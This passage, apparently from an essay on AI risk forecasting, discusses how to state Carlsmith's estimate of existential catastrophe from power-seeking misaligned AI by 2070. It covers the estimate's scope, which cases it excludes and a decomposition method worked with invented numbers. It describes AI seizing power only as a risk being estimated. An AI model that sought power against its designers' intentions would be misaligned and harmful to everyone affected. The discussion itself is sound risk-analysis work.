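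But if the number is left out, many readers will treat the missing risk as zero. Dai asked only for a rough figure. Carlsmith was willing to publish a 5% estimate that he called highly unstable and that could range from 0.1% to 40%, so he could have given an equally rough range for the risks he left out and said that he had thought about them less.

### What an estimate should state

A reader needs five pieces of information to interpret an estimate like Carlsmith's.

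| What to state | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Event | Existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction |
| Cause | AI systems that seek power because of problems with their objectives |
| Whose intentions | The designers' |
| Date | By 2070 |
| What is left out | AI that seeks power because its designers want it to, other misuse, war, and misaligned AI that does its damage without seeking power. He gives no figure for these. |

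Two sentences are enough to state the estimate and what it leaves out. *Carlsmith estimates a greater than 10% chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways their designers did not intend and cause an existential catastrophe. This excludes catastrophes in which AI seizes power because its designers want it to, and other ways AI could ruin the future.* In a headline, "over 10% from misaligned AI alone" is only two words longer than "over 10% from AI".

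Quotations of the figure should also keep the word "over". Bensinger complained that when people publish only the lower end of their range, readers remember it as the estimate. Carlsmith's ">10%" could mean 11% or 30%, so rounding it to 10% probably understates his estimate.

Writers are most likely to leave out whose intentions count, and even people who had read the whole report weren't always sure about it. One commenter on the draft asked about a "crazy teenager" who builds a misaligned APS system in a basement when alignment is easy for everyone else. Because the teenager doesn't want the AI to seize power, the catastrophe is the kind of risk Carlsmith set out to estimate, although it doesn't fit his third premise. If the teenager built the AI to destroy the world, and it did, the estimate would exclude the catastrophe. Readers can't tell from a summary that mentions only "dangerous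 AI" that the estimate treats these cases differently.

The guess at what is left out is the hardest item to supply. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* suggests one way to produce it, by starting from the total. The forecaster first estimates the chance of any catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), then the share of those catastrophes that involve losing control of the AI, and then the chance that such a catastrophe is unrecoverable. With invented values of 40%, 50% and 25%, the product is 5%, the same as Carlsmith's original figure. But the 50% share also means that half of the catastrophes don't involve loss of control. If a quarter of those are also unrecoverable, they add another 5%, and the total is 10%.

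The method makes it hard to forget that there is a second half, but the guess is no more reliable, because the forecaster still has to invent the first number.

Readers can often ask what a published estimate covers if its scope isn't stated. In another forum discussion, someone asked whether a forecaster's number covered all existential risk from AI or only misalignment. The answer was "Just adversarial optimization / misalignment."
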